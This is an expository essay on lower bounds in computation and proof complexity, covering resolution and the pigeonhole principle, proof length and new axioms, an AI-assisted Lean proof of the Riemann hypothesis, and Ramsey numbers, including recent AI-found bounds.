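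On 24 November OpenAI proved that, over any field (a number system with the usual four operations), an arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions and subtractions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the textbook method. Unlike the bound for the permanent, this one has an explicit constant. For matrices with up to about 600 rows, an older bound of roughly 2.5n^2 is stronger.

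Maier outlines the proof by contradiction. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 would let us repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. But a companion theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and repeated shrinking would eventually go below it.

The number 9/4 comes from a geometric model in which the cost of sharing information behaves like a distance. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) describes three points at the tips of a tripod with arms of length 1. Each pair of tips is 2 apart along the arms, so the three distances add up to 6. The cost of sharing one bit among all three tips is 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4.

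The bound covers algorithms that only add, subtract, multiply and divide. A computer can also read the digits of a number, which sometimes saves multiplications. For example, 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 normally takes two multiplications, but a computer can pack the numbers into 5,003 and 2,004 and multiply once to get 10,026,012. The middle group of digits, 026, is the answer. This trick doesn't save much work, since longer numbers take longer to multiply, but the theorem doesn't rule out a better one. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out that there is no corresponding bound for Boolean circuits.

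OpenAI also found how many steps the Fourier transform takes. The transform turns n measurements, such as samples of a sound, into the strengths of n frequencies. Computing each frequency separately takes about n^2 steps, while the fast Fourier transform, from the 1960s, takes about n log n. Improvements before the November result were tiny. The algorithm in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) takes about n(log n)^0.997 steps, which for a million measurements is less than 1% fewer than the fast Fourier transform takes, ignoring constant factors.

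Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that the true count is n(log n)^(1/2+o(1)), or about n√(log n), and that OpenAI proved both the upper and lower bounds. For a million measurements, n√(log n) is about 4.5 times smaller than n log n. The count is of linear gates, each of which adds fixed multiples of two earlier values. Like the matrix bound, the result doesn't cover programs that work on bits.

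### Whether irreducibility can be proved

These theorems show that it is possible to prove that a natural computation has no shortcut. However intelligent an AI is, it can't find an arithmetic method that multiplies all pairs of 10,000-row matrices with fewer than 500 million multiplications or divisions. But the theorems also show that people can be wrong about how much computation is unavoidable. Many theorists expected matrix multiplication to have an exponent of 2, but it turned out to be harder than that, though easier than the best algorithms suggested.

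Wolfram's question about the centre column of Rule 30 still looks much harder. The input for the nth cell is just the number n, which takes about log n digits to write, so a bound of n steps is exponential in the length of the input. For Boolean circuits, no one has proved anything close to that for a natural problem in NP. Zhou describes a result by Weis that gives a bound larger than any constant multiple of the input length, and extends it to certain ways of writing SAT formulas as bits. Proving P ≠ NP means ruling out every polynomial running time, so this result is still far from a proof.

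Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity in December 2026 that he didn't expect a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. He argues that we have no real understanding of computation. A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm for problems such as finding large cliques, including every neural network of feasible size, whatever its weights.

A commenter named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. He compared the problem to the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Someone a few hundred years ago could have called proving it hopeless because a proof must rule out every possible denser arrangement, yet mathematicians eventually proved it.

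Aaronson is more optimistic than Fortnow. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96%. A day later, after the matrix and Fourier results, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off.

Recent proofs are a reason to doubt confident pessimism about proving that no shortcut exists. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, admits that before November it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove 9/4 optimal. But the new proofs don't provide a method for Boolean circuits, so they are only weak evidence that P versus NP will be resolved soon. Even a proof of P ≠ NP might not slow mathematicians down much because, as Fortnow notes, programs could still work well on the SAT problems people care about.

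## How long proofs must be and how new axioms shorten them

A fast algorithm for SAT would let a computer find a proof whenever a short one exists, but it couldn't help with a theorem that has only long proofs. Proof complexity is the study of how long proofs have to be. Researchers fix a proof system and ask how the length of a statement's shortest proof, in lines or symbols, grows with the length of the statement.

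Researchers in proof complexity mostly study refutations, which are proofs that a logical formula is unsatisfiable. A satisfiable formula has a short certificate, namely a setting of its variables that makes it true. For an unsatisfiable formula with n variables, the obvious evidence is a table of all 2^n settings, and nobody knows whether something shorter always exists. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that NP equals coNP exactly if some proof system has a refutation of polynomial length for every unsatisfiable formula.

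If P = NP, then NP = coNP, because swapping an algorithm's yes and no answers solves the opposite problem. Showing that no proof system has short refutations of all unsatisfiable formulas would prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP. The Cook–Reckhow programme aims to show that one proof system after another does not have short refutations of all such formulas, starting with weak systems.

### Pigeons and holes

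Resolution is the best-studied weak proof system, and most modern SAT solvers rely on it. Each line of a proof is a clause, and the only important rule combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to give "A or B". A refutation ends with the empty clause, which can't be true.

The standard test is the pigeonhole principle, which holds that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole in a set of n holes. To state its negation as a formula, we use one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. Some clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and others forbid any two pigeons to share one. For example, "pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or hole 2" and "pigeons 1 and 2 are not both in hole 1" combine to give "pigeon 1 is in hole 2 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1".

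In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with n. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi later gave a simpler proof that any such refutation needs at least 2^(n/20) lines for large n. They consider only arrangements that fill every hole with one pigeon and leave one pigeon out. In those arrangements, "pigeon 1 is not in hole 1" means that some other pigeon is there, so they can rewrite every clause as a list of possible placements.

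Each clause in a refutation follows from the requirement that certain pigeons have holes. A starting clause needs at most one pigeon, and the empty clause needs all of them. A clause produced by resolution needs at most as many pigeons as its two parent clauses need in total, so some clause along the way needs between a third and two thirds of the pigeons. For any pigeon this clause needs and any it doesn't, some arrangement that leaves out only the needed pigeon makes the clause false, and giving that pigeon the other one's hole makes it true. The clause must therefore list the needed pigeon's placement in that hole. Each such pair gives a different placement, so the clause lists at least 2n^2/9 of them.

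But if a refutation is short, all its long clauses, those with at least n^2/10 placements, can be removed. Some placement appears in about a tenth of them. Making that placement satisfies those clauses, so they can be dropped. What remains is a refutation for one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. If the original refutation had fewer than 2^(n/20) lines, about n/3 such rounds would remove every long clause and leave roughly two thirds of the holes. But a refutation for that many holes still needs a long clause, so no refutation can have fewer than 2^(n/20) lines.

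For 2,000 holes, the bound is 2^100 lines, which would take about 40,000 years to write at 10^18 lines a second. The bound applies to every solver that reasons by resolution, no matter how it selects its steps.

The cutting planes proof system avoids the problem. Each line of a proof is an inequality between whole numbers. For three pigeons, let a, b and c each be 1 if the corresponding pigeon is in hole 1, and 0 otherwise. No two pigeons share the hole, so a + b, a + c and b + c are each at most 1. Adding these gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3, and dividing by 2 and rounding down gives a + b + c ≤ 1. Similar steps extend this to all the pigeons, so each hole has at most one pigeon, and n holes have at most n in total. But each of the n + 1 pigeons has a hole, so the total is also at least n + 1, a contradiction. For 2,000 holes, this takes about four billion additions, roughly the number of clauses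 in the formula.

Resolution can also prove the pigeonhole principle briefly if it may define new variables, which is called extended resolution. Cook found such a proof in 1976. It removes the last pigeon and the last hole, and if another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves that pigeon to the hole the last pigeon left. New variables describe this smaller arrangement, and repeating the construction eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole. The proof has polynomial length, so the exponential length of ordinary resolution proofs comes from the lack of definitions.

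*Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) shows that even (ab)c = a(bc) has no short resolution proof when written as a formula about binary numbers of a fixed length. Mathematicians can prove it for all whole numbers in a few lines by induction.

### Systems without a known lower bound

Frege systems are the proof systems found in logic textbooks, and each line of a Frege proof can be any formula. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that they have polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Nobody has proved that any family of formulas requires Frege proofs of more than polynomial length.

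Researchers have made progress by restricting the formulas that can appear as lines of a proof. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1988 that the pigeonhole principle has no polynomial-length proofs in bounded-depth Frege, where formulas have a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or". The next step was AC0[p]-Frege, whose formulas can also count modulo a prime p. Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky had proved lower bounds for the corresponding circuits by 1987, but researchers couldn't adapt their method to proofs. The method replaces each formula with a simple polynomial that nearly always has the right value, but a valid step between two formulas may no longer be valid between the polynomials that replace them.

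In September 2026 an amended form of the method worked for resolution over parities, a simple part of AC0[2]-Frege in which each line is a list of alternatives such as "an odd number of these variables are true". Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, multiplies every line by a single polynomial f, chosen to repair the broken steps, so the refutation ends in f instead of 1. He then shows that simple polynomial reasoning can't derive f from the pigeonhole conditions.

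His theorem shows that for n = 2^k holes with k-bit labels, a proof needs at least e^(n/(32768k^2)) lines when k is at least 32. At k = 32 there are about 4.3 billion holes and the minimum is about 4 × 10^55 lines, though the formula itself has about 4 × 10^28 clauses. Claude and GPT models helped with the mathematics, and Lean has checked the main results.

In *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials*, Pang (2026) turned Braun's idea into a general method, also with AI help. In *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, Conneryd (2026) then used the method to prove a lower bound for AC0[p]-Frege with two layers, and credits AI models with most of the ideas. He also showed that the method can't give a bound for three or more layers with the same random formulas, so the general problem was still open at the end of October.

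| Proof system | What a line can be | Formulas that need more than polynomial length |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A clause | Haken, 1985 |
| Bounded-depth Frege | A formula with a fixed number of layers | Ajtai, 1988 |
| Cutting planes | An inequality between whole numbers | Pavel Pudlák, 1997 |
| Resolution over parities | A list of odd-or-even conditions | Braun, 2026 |
| AC0[p]-Frege | A layered formula that can count remainders | Two layers only: Conneryd, 2026 |
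| Frege | Any formula | None known |
| Extended resolution | A clause, with new variables as needed | None known |

de Rezende, Ghannane and colleagues (2026), in *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems*, restrict Frege proofs in another way. They prove a lower bound for proofs that have to derive a line again each time they use it, and whose lines are somewhat shorter than the formula being refuted.

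Theorists have candidates for formulas that are hard even for the strongest systems in the table. Jan Krajíček and Razborov conjecture that Extended Frege, which is about as powerful as extended resolution, has no polynomial-length proof that any function needs circuits of more than polynomial size. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) describes this conjecture and Razborov's proofs of similar statements for much weaker systems. If the conjecture is true, the lower bounds that theorists most want have no short proofs in Extended Frege, though they might still have short proofs in ordinary mathematics.

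### Finding a short proof when one exists

A short proof can still be hard to find. A proof system is automatizable if an algorithm can find a refutation in time polynomial in the length of the formula and of its shortest refutation. Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, prove that resolution isn't automatizable unless P = NP.

Any 3-SAT formula F can be converted into a second formula G that encodes a version of the claim that F has a refutation of a certain length. If F is satisfiable, this claim is false and G has a short refutation. An assignment that satisfies F must make at least one literal true in every line of the supposed refutation of F. Following these true literals from line to line leads to a contradiction at the empty clause, which has no literals. If F is unsatisfiable, every resolution refutation of G is extremely long.

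If G has size 10,000, its shortest refutation has very roughly 10,000 lines when F is satisfiable and at least 2^100 lines when F is not. A program that always found a nearly shortest refutation could therefore solve 3-SAT. We could run it on G for the longest time it might need when F is satisfiable, and F would be satisfiable exactly if the program found a refutation in that time.

This argument doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutations of October 2026 don't affect it. An earlier result by Ian Mertz and colleagues did depend on the hypothesis and is no longer supported. Like other NP-hardness results, the theorem is about the worst case. It also allows partial speedups. If a 3-SAT formula with n variables has a refutation of polynomial length, a known algorithm finds one in about 2^√n steps instead of 2^n, ignoring slower-growing factors in the exponent.

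Stronger systems have shorter proofs but aren't necessarily easier to search. Krajíček and Pudlák showed that Extended Frege isn't automatizable if the RSA encryption system is secure. But a stronger system can be useful for proving things about a weaker one. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) shows that bounded-depth Frege can prove, with fairly short proofs, that many formulas have only long resolution refutations.

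### Shorter proofs from stronger axioms

Adding axioms can shorten proofs even more than adding definitions. Let S be any consistent list of axioms that a computer can generate and that includes basic arithmetic. Using Gödel's technique, we can write a sentence equivalent to "S has no proof of this sentence with at most 10^100 symbols".

If S had such a proof, the sentence would be false. But S could then prove the sentence false by verifying that finite proof, which would make S inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true. S can even prove it by checking every text of up to 10^100 symbols, but every proof of it in S has more than 10^100 symbols. If we add the axiom that S is consistent, this argument becomes a short proof.

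In 1936 Gödel announced a much more general result. In first-order arithmetic, statements can be about all numbers. In second-order arithmetic they can also be about all sets of numbers, in third-order arithmetic about all sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, infinitely many theorems have a proof of some length k at one order but no proof shorter than f(k) at the order below. For example, f(k) could be 2^(2^k).

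Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a short argument in 1971 that no computable function can limit the savings. Suppose A is a statement S can't prove, and some computable function limits how much adding A as an axiom can shorten proofs. For any statement B, "A or B" follows from A in a few lines. The function would then give a maximum length for the shortest proof of "A or B" in S, if one exists. A computer could check every text up to that length to determine whether B follows from S together with "not A". No algorithm can do this for every B, because "not A" is consistent with S and S includes arithmetic.

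That argument measures length in symbols, while Gödel counted lines. Lines can be arbitrarily long, so infinitely many proofs have ten lines and a computer can't check them all. In 1994, Buss published a proof of Gödel's claim for the usual versions of arithmetic. He found infinitely many theorems that can all be proved within some fixed number of lines at the higher order, while the number of lines they need at the lower order has no limit.

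### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987, in *A Curious Inference*, the philosopher George Boolos gave an example that doesn't refer to proofs at all. It has five premises:

1. f(x, 1) = 2
2. f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
3. f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
4. The number 1 has property D.
5. If x has property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. Under the premises, f(1, y) = 2y, f(2, y) = 2^y, and f(3, y) is a tower of y 2s, each the exponent of the one below. Therefore f(3, 4) is 65,536. The value of f(5, 3) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

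The obvious proof starts from 1 and uses premise 5 to go up one number at a time until it reaches f(5, 5). Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, explain that the shortest first-order proof without cuts (a kind of intermediate lemma) has a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5). *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) adds that allowing cuts wouldn't help, because first-order logic can't express the lemma that the short proof needs.

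Second-order logic can express it, because it allows statements about all properties, and Boolos's proof in that logic takes about a page. Here, a property is inductive if 1 has it and x + 1 has it whenever x does. A number is reachable if it has every inductive property. The proof shows that f(x, y) is reachable whenever y is, first for x = 1 and then for each larger x in turn.

This holds for x = 1 because f(1, 1) is 2 and each later value is 2 more than the last. Suppose it holds for x. Then f(x + 1, 1) is 2, which is reachable, and premise 3 gives each later value of f(x + 1, y) by applying f(x, ·) to the previous value, so these values are reachable too. Applying this step four times, starting from x = 1, proves the claim for x = 5. Since 5 is reachable, so is f(5, 5), and since D is an inductive property, f(5, 5) has it.

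Benzmüller and colleagues tested whether automated theorem provers could find this proof, and none could without help. The researchers then supplied two definitions by hand, one of an inductive property and the other of the condition that f(x, y) is reachable. With these, the prover E found a proof in 13.8 seconds using 45 inferences, while Zipperposition took 85.7 seconds and Leo-III took 231 seconds. When the researchers combined the two definitions into one, E took about a fifth of a second. The provers discovered all the lemmas themselves.

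The designers built the provers to avoid cuts, so the provers didn't invent the definitions themselves. Avoiding cuts keeps the search manageable but also excludes short proofs like this one. Benzmüller and colleagues suggest that a program could try definitions of this kind whenever a problem defines a function step by step, as premises 1 to 3 do, and that machine learning might help. This seems plausible, since both definitions are standard in logic. But the experiment only tested what the provers could do once somebody had chosen the right definitions.

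### Seventeen million lines for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and, in its simplest form, concerns how many primes there are up to n. Around a number x, about one number in ln x is prime. The hypothesis implies that adding up these chances for the numbers up to n estimates the number of primes with an error not much larger than √n. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized version of the hypothesis, which applies to a wider family of functions.

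The proof is a Lean library of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day. They had confirmed that the library compiles, that it proves Mathlib's standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of the same proof, which also found no errors.

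Checking it was therefore quick, but reading it would take far longer. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), an AI-written version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called a "massive, unreadable travesty of 'slop.'" Someone who read 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it.

Alpöge expects a much shorter proof, and wrote in his announcement that his intuition "insists it will be massively simplified, likely immediately" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A shortened version followed on 25 November, five days after the original, and Rubinstein has set up a separate check of it.

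There is good reason to expect further reductions, because the library depends directly only on Mathlib and has to prove any other published result it uses. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If Mathlib included those results, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would become shorter without any new ideas. The results would still have to be proved, but other theorems could use them too.

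Writing an account that people can understand is harder than shortening the code. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but the draft of 22 November still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Alessandro Masullo's separate, human-written 940-page manuscript isn't a shorter alternative yet, because readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to take years to distil the ideas in Alpöge's proof.

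Given Mathlib, the 17 million lines are only an upper limit on the length of the shortest Lean proof, which could be a thousand times shorter. The first proof found is often far from the shortest. For example, researchers had a five-page algorithm for 3SUM within weeks of the original result.

To show that the Riemann hypothesis needs a long proof, someone would have to rule out every shorter one. There are about 10^100,000 texts of 50,000 characters, or roughly a thousand lines of code, so checking them all is infeasible. Haken could rule out short resolution proofs because resolution has one simple rule. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for Frege systems, and Lean can express far more than they can. The length of a computer-generated proof is weak evidence that the theorem needs a long one, even when a SAT solver's proof fills petabytes, because a shorter proof may still exist.

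### Whether new axioms can always help

We can always give a true statement a short proof by adding the statement itself as an axiom, but this is useless unless we have some other reason to believe it. A new axiom is useful if we can justify it with less effort than the long proof would take. The axiom that S is consistent meets this condition for anyone who already trusts S. Definitions need even less justification because they don't assume anything new, and the short proofs of the pigeonhole principle and Boolos's inference need no extra assumptions about the objects involved.

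If a list of axioms is consistent, includes arithmetic and can be generated by a computer, some of the statements it proves have extraordinarily long shortest proofs. No computable function of a statement's length can limit the length of its shortest proof, because a computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by checking every text up to that limit, which is impossible for such axioms. New axioms can shorten many of these proofs, but the same argument applies to the new list, so other statements still have only long proofs.

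This doesn't depend on any unproved assumption and applies to an AI as much as to a person, but it doesn't identify which statements have only long proofs. The known examples are mostly artificial, although Harvey Friedman found some about finite trees. For each n, he considered the claim that in any long enough list of trees, where the ith has at most i + n points, some tree fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove this claim for each n, but as n increases, the length of the shortest proof grows faster than the function in Boolos's example, whereas stronger axioms can prove the claim for every n at once.

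No one knows whether any proof system has short refutations for all unsatisfiable propositional formulas. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists expect, then in every proof system, whatever axioms and definitions it allows, the shortest refutations of some formulas grow faster than any polynomial in the formula's length. If NP and coNP are equal, some system has polynomial-length refutations for all of these formulas, but finding them could still be hard.

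## Ramsey numbers and exhaustive computer proofs

SAT solvers have produced some of the longest proofs on record, several of them in Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure can get before some pattern becomes unavoidable. Its central quantities, the Ramsey numbers, are a good test case for whether a question needs a fixed amount of computation. Computers have done most of the work on small Ramsey numbers but almost none on how fast Ramsey numbers grow.

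The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n such that any group of n people includes r people who all know each other or s people who are all strangers. Mathematicians usually describe this as colouring every link in a network with one of two colours.

The smallest interesting case is R(3,3) = 6. Five people aren't enough. If they sit at a round table and each knows only the two people sitting next to them, any three include two who aren't neighbours, so no three all know each other. Each person is a stranger to exactly two others, but those two sit side by side and know each other, so no three are all strangers.

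Take any six people and pick one, Ann. She either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows Bob, Carol and Dan. If any two of them know each other, those two and Ann all know each other. If no two of them do, then Bob, Carol and Dan are all strangers to each other. If Ann is instead a stranger to three people, the same argument works with acquaintances and strangers swapped.

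A computer could also prove this by checking all 2^15 = 32,768 ways for the 15 pairs among six people to be acquainted or not. That method soon becomes hopeless for larger numbers. The ranges in the table come from Radziszowski's survey *Small Ramsey Numbers* (1994), last revised in April 2026. The last two columns are for a group whose size is the known value or, if the value is unknown, the lowest value still possible.

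| Ramsey number | Value or range | Pairs of people | Patterns to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(3,3) | 6 | 15 | 32,768 |
| R(4,4) | 18 | 153 | 10^46 |
| R(4,5) | 25 | 300 | 10^90 |
| R(3,10) | 40 or 41 | 780 | 10^235 |
| R(5,5) | 43 to 46 | 903 | 10^272 |
| R(6,6) | 102 to 160 | 5,151 | 10^1,551 |

Checking 10^18 patterns a second for a century would cover all the patterns for a group of 14 people, which has 91 pairs. We could save work by treating patterns as the same if they differ only in who has which name. But there are only about 6 × 10^52 ways to name 43 people, so at least 10^219 patterns would remain.

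Robert Greenwood and Andrew Gleason proved by hand in 1955 that R(4,4) = 18. They already knew that R(3,4) = 9. In a group of 18, any one person knows at least nine of the other 17 or is a stranger to at least nine. If she knows nine, they include either four mutual strangers or three mutual acquaintances, who make four with her. The other case is the same with the roles swapped. Seventeen people aren't enough, because if they sit at a round table and each knows only those 1, 2, 4 or 8 places away, no four are all acquaintances or all strangers.

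### R(4,5) and R(5,5)

McKay and Radziszowski used a computer to prove in 1995 that R(4,5) = 25. A counterexample would be a group of 25 people with no four mutual acquaintances and no five mutual strangers. The people any one member knows can't include three mutual acquaintances, because that member would make a fourth, so there are at most 13 of them, since R(3,5) = 14. The people that member doesn't know can't include four mutual strangers, so there are at most 17 of them, since R(4,4) = 18.

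McKay and Radziszowski had catalogues of the possible patterns within each of these smaller groups. Their program took one pattern from each catalogue and tried to fill in the pairs between the two groups, a step called gluing. Every attempt failed. Thibault Gauthier and Chad Brown verified the result in 2024 with the proof checker HOL4.

Geoffrey Exoo found a suitable pattern for 42 people in 1989, so R(5,5) is at least 43. Given R(4,5) = 25, Greenwood and Gleason's argument shows that R(5,5) is at most 50. McKay and Radziszowski lowered this upper bound to 49 in 1997. Angeltveit and McKay lowered it to 48 in *R(5,5) ≤ 48* (2017), using about two trillion gluing operations.

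Angeltveit and McKay proved the current limit in *R(5,5) ≤ 46* (2024). In a group of 46 with no five mutual acquaintances and no five mutual strangers, each person would know between 21 and 24 others. If a person knows 21 others, there are about 5.6 × 10^17 possible patterns of acquaintance among those 21, far too many to glue. Angeltveit and McKay avoided most of them with an identity that holds in any group of n people. For a person who knows d others, the identity uses the number of acquainted pairs among the people she doesn't know, minus the number among the people she does know, minus d(n − 2d)/2. These results add up to zero over the whole group. At the round table for five, for example, each person contributes 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.

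In the supposed group of 46, nearly everyone would contribute at least 1 to a total that must be zero. The exceptions are people whose acquaintances include unusually many acquainted pairs, or whose strangers include unusually few. The group must contain such people, because otherwise the total would be at least 46. Only about 376,000 patterns among a person's acquaintances have that many acquainted pairs. Angeltveit and McKay then proved that they could also skip some of the slowest gluings.

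Angeltveit's programs took about 30 years of processor time and produced 8,485,247 patterns for 37 people, none of which could be extended to 38. McKay repeated the whole computation with different programs and mostly different methods, which took another 50 years of processor time. He started with about 12 million ways for two people's acquaintances to overlap. The first round of gluing left 15,248, the second left 17, and the third left none.

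Specialists widely believe that the true value is 43. Searches have found 656 patterns for 42 people, but a great deal of computation has failed to find one for 43. According to Angeltveit and McKay's earlier paper, unpublished work shows that any other 42-person pattern would share no 37-person part with any of the 656. These results don't rule out a pattern for 43 that looks nothing like the known ones.

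### Better lower bounds from AI systems

Raising a lower bound on a Ramsey number takes only one pattern, which a computer can check, while lowering an upper bound requires ruling out every pattern of a given size. Recent AI progress on small Ramsey numbers has mostly been on lower bounds.

*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) raised nine lower bounds on Ramsey numbers using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites search programs with a language model and keeps those that score well. A program's score depends on the size of the largest valid pattern it finds, with a small bonus if it also finds a bigger pattern that is almost valid. The largest gain was for R(4,19), from 213 to 219. A program that worked for one Ramsey number generally didn't work for others.

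In *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, Cremer (2026) raised the lower bound for R(8,10) from 343 to 345 and for R(6,8) from 134 to 135. He suggested strategies, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote and ran the programs. For R(8,10), the program started from a published pattern for 342 people and added a copy of one person, which created 10,146 forbidden groups (eight mutual acquaintances or ten mutual strangers). It then changed one pair at a time, choosing changes that removed more forbidden groups than they created. Four runs, taking about half an hour in total, reduced the count to 102, then 30, 6 and 0.

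Adding another person was harder. The count of forbidden groups started at 19,271, and five hours of search reduced it to 7. Near a solution, breaking one forbidden group often creates several others, so the program first made changes elsewhere that didn't change the count but made the remaining groups easier to break. It also copied small pieces from earlier patterns, even when this temporarily raised the count. One such step raised it from 1 to 73 before further repairs brought it to zero. Checking the finished pattern takes a few seconds.

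The upper bound for R(8,10) is still 4,402, so raising the lower bound by two closes about 0.05% of the gap. theHigherGeometer considers Cremer's search a reasonable use of AI because theory gives almost no help with these numbers and computation is nearly the only method available.

There has also been some progress on exact values. Angeltveit (2026), in *An exact value for the Ramsey number R(K5, K5−e)*, used SAT solvers to show that this number, a slightly easier relative of R(5,5), is 30. This means that any group of 30 people, but not every group of 29, contains five mutual acquaintances or five people among whom at most one pair know each other.

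OpenAI's release of October 2026 contains several results in Ramsey theory. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists results on cycles, high-dimensional cubes and patterns of points in space. None of its titles mentions R(5,5). One is about how fast Ramsey numbers grow, a question on which theory has done much better than on exact values.

### How fast Ramsey numbers grow

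In 1935 Paul Erdős and George Szekeres proved that R(k, k) is at most 4^k. Start with 4^k people and pick one. Keep the larger group, either the people she knows or the people she doesn't, and label her "knows" or "doesn't know" accordingly. Then pick someone from the group you kept and repeat. The group roughly halves each time, so there are enough people for 2k − 1 picks, and at least k of the people picked must have the same label. If the label is "knows", each of them knows everyone picked later, so all k know each other. Otherwise all k are strangers.

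In 1947, Erdős used random coin tosses to prove a lower bound of about 2^(k/2) for R(k,k). Take 1,024 people and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether they know each other. A particular group of 20 has 190 pairs, so the chance that all of them come out the same way is 2/2^190, or 2^−189. There are fewer than 2^139 groups of 20, so the expected number of groups whose pairs all match is below 2^−50. Some pattern of tosses must therefore have no such group. This proves in a few lines, without checking any individual pattern, that R(20,20) is above 1,024.

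Nobody lowered the 4 in 4^k for 88 years. *An exponential improvement for diagonal Ramsey* (2023), by Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe, reduced it to 4 − 1/128 for all large enough k. The proof builds structures called books. A book is a group of t mutual acquaintances together with a second, much larger group whose members all know everyone in the first. If the second group contains k − t mutual acquaintances, adding the first group makes k. The second group can therefore be smaller than R(k, k) and still be large enough to finish the argument. The hard part is finding a book with a large enough second group.

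Gupta, Ndiaye and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the CGMS upper bound on Ramsey numbers*, shortened the proof and lowered the base to 3.8. At k = 100, this makes the bound about 170 times smaller than 4^k, ignoring slower-growing factors. *Some recent results in Ramsey theory* (2026) outlines a later, much shorter proof of the 2023 theorem. Nobody has improved the exponential rate of the lower bound in almost eighty years, according to *An improved algebraic construction for Ramsey numbers* (2026).

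Mathematicians have had more success when one of the two numbers stays fixed. The 1935 argument also shows that R(6, k) grows no faster than k^5, but from 1977 the best lower bound was about k^3.5. *Off-diagonal Ramsey numbers* (Bradač, 2026) raised the exponent to 4, and an internal OpenAI model then used Bradač's ideas to raise it to 5. The upper and lower bounds now agree except for powers of log k, and the same is true for any other fixed number in place of 6. According to *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos* (Macdonald, 2026), the model's improvement came a few weeks after Bradač posted his proof.

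Bradač's construction starts from a finite geometry in which points stand for directions, and two points are linked if their directions are perpendicular. In ordinary space, at most three directions can all be perpendicular to each other. A similar limit in the finite geometry prevents large groups of points that are all linked to each other, whatever the size of the network. Bradač then combines copies of this structure and picks points from the result at random, which makes large groups with no links unlikely too.

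AI systems have done well at questions like this. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, includes a proof about Ramsey numbers with more than two colours. If every pair of 17 points is joined by a line in one of three colours, some three points are joined by lines of the same colour. The new theorem shows that the number of points needed to guarantee such a triangle grows faster than 2^c, 10^c or any other exponential as the number of colours c increases.

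None of these theorems helps with R(5,5). The improved upper bounds hold only when k is large enough, and even if the 3.8^k bound held at k = 5, it would give about 792, while Angeltveit and McKay proved an upper bound of 46.

### Cube-and-conquer

The largest computer proofs in Ramsey theory use forced moves to cover every case without exhaustive search. Suppose we want to colour the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that a, b and a + b never all have the same colour, where a and b can be equal. Let 1 be red. Then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, so 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. But now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. If 1 is blue, the same argument works with the colours swapped, so these few steps rule out all 32 colourings.

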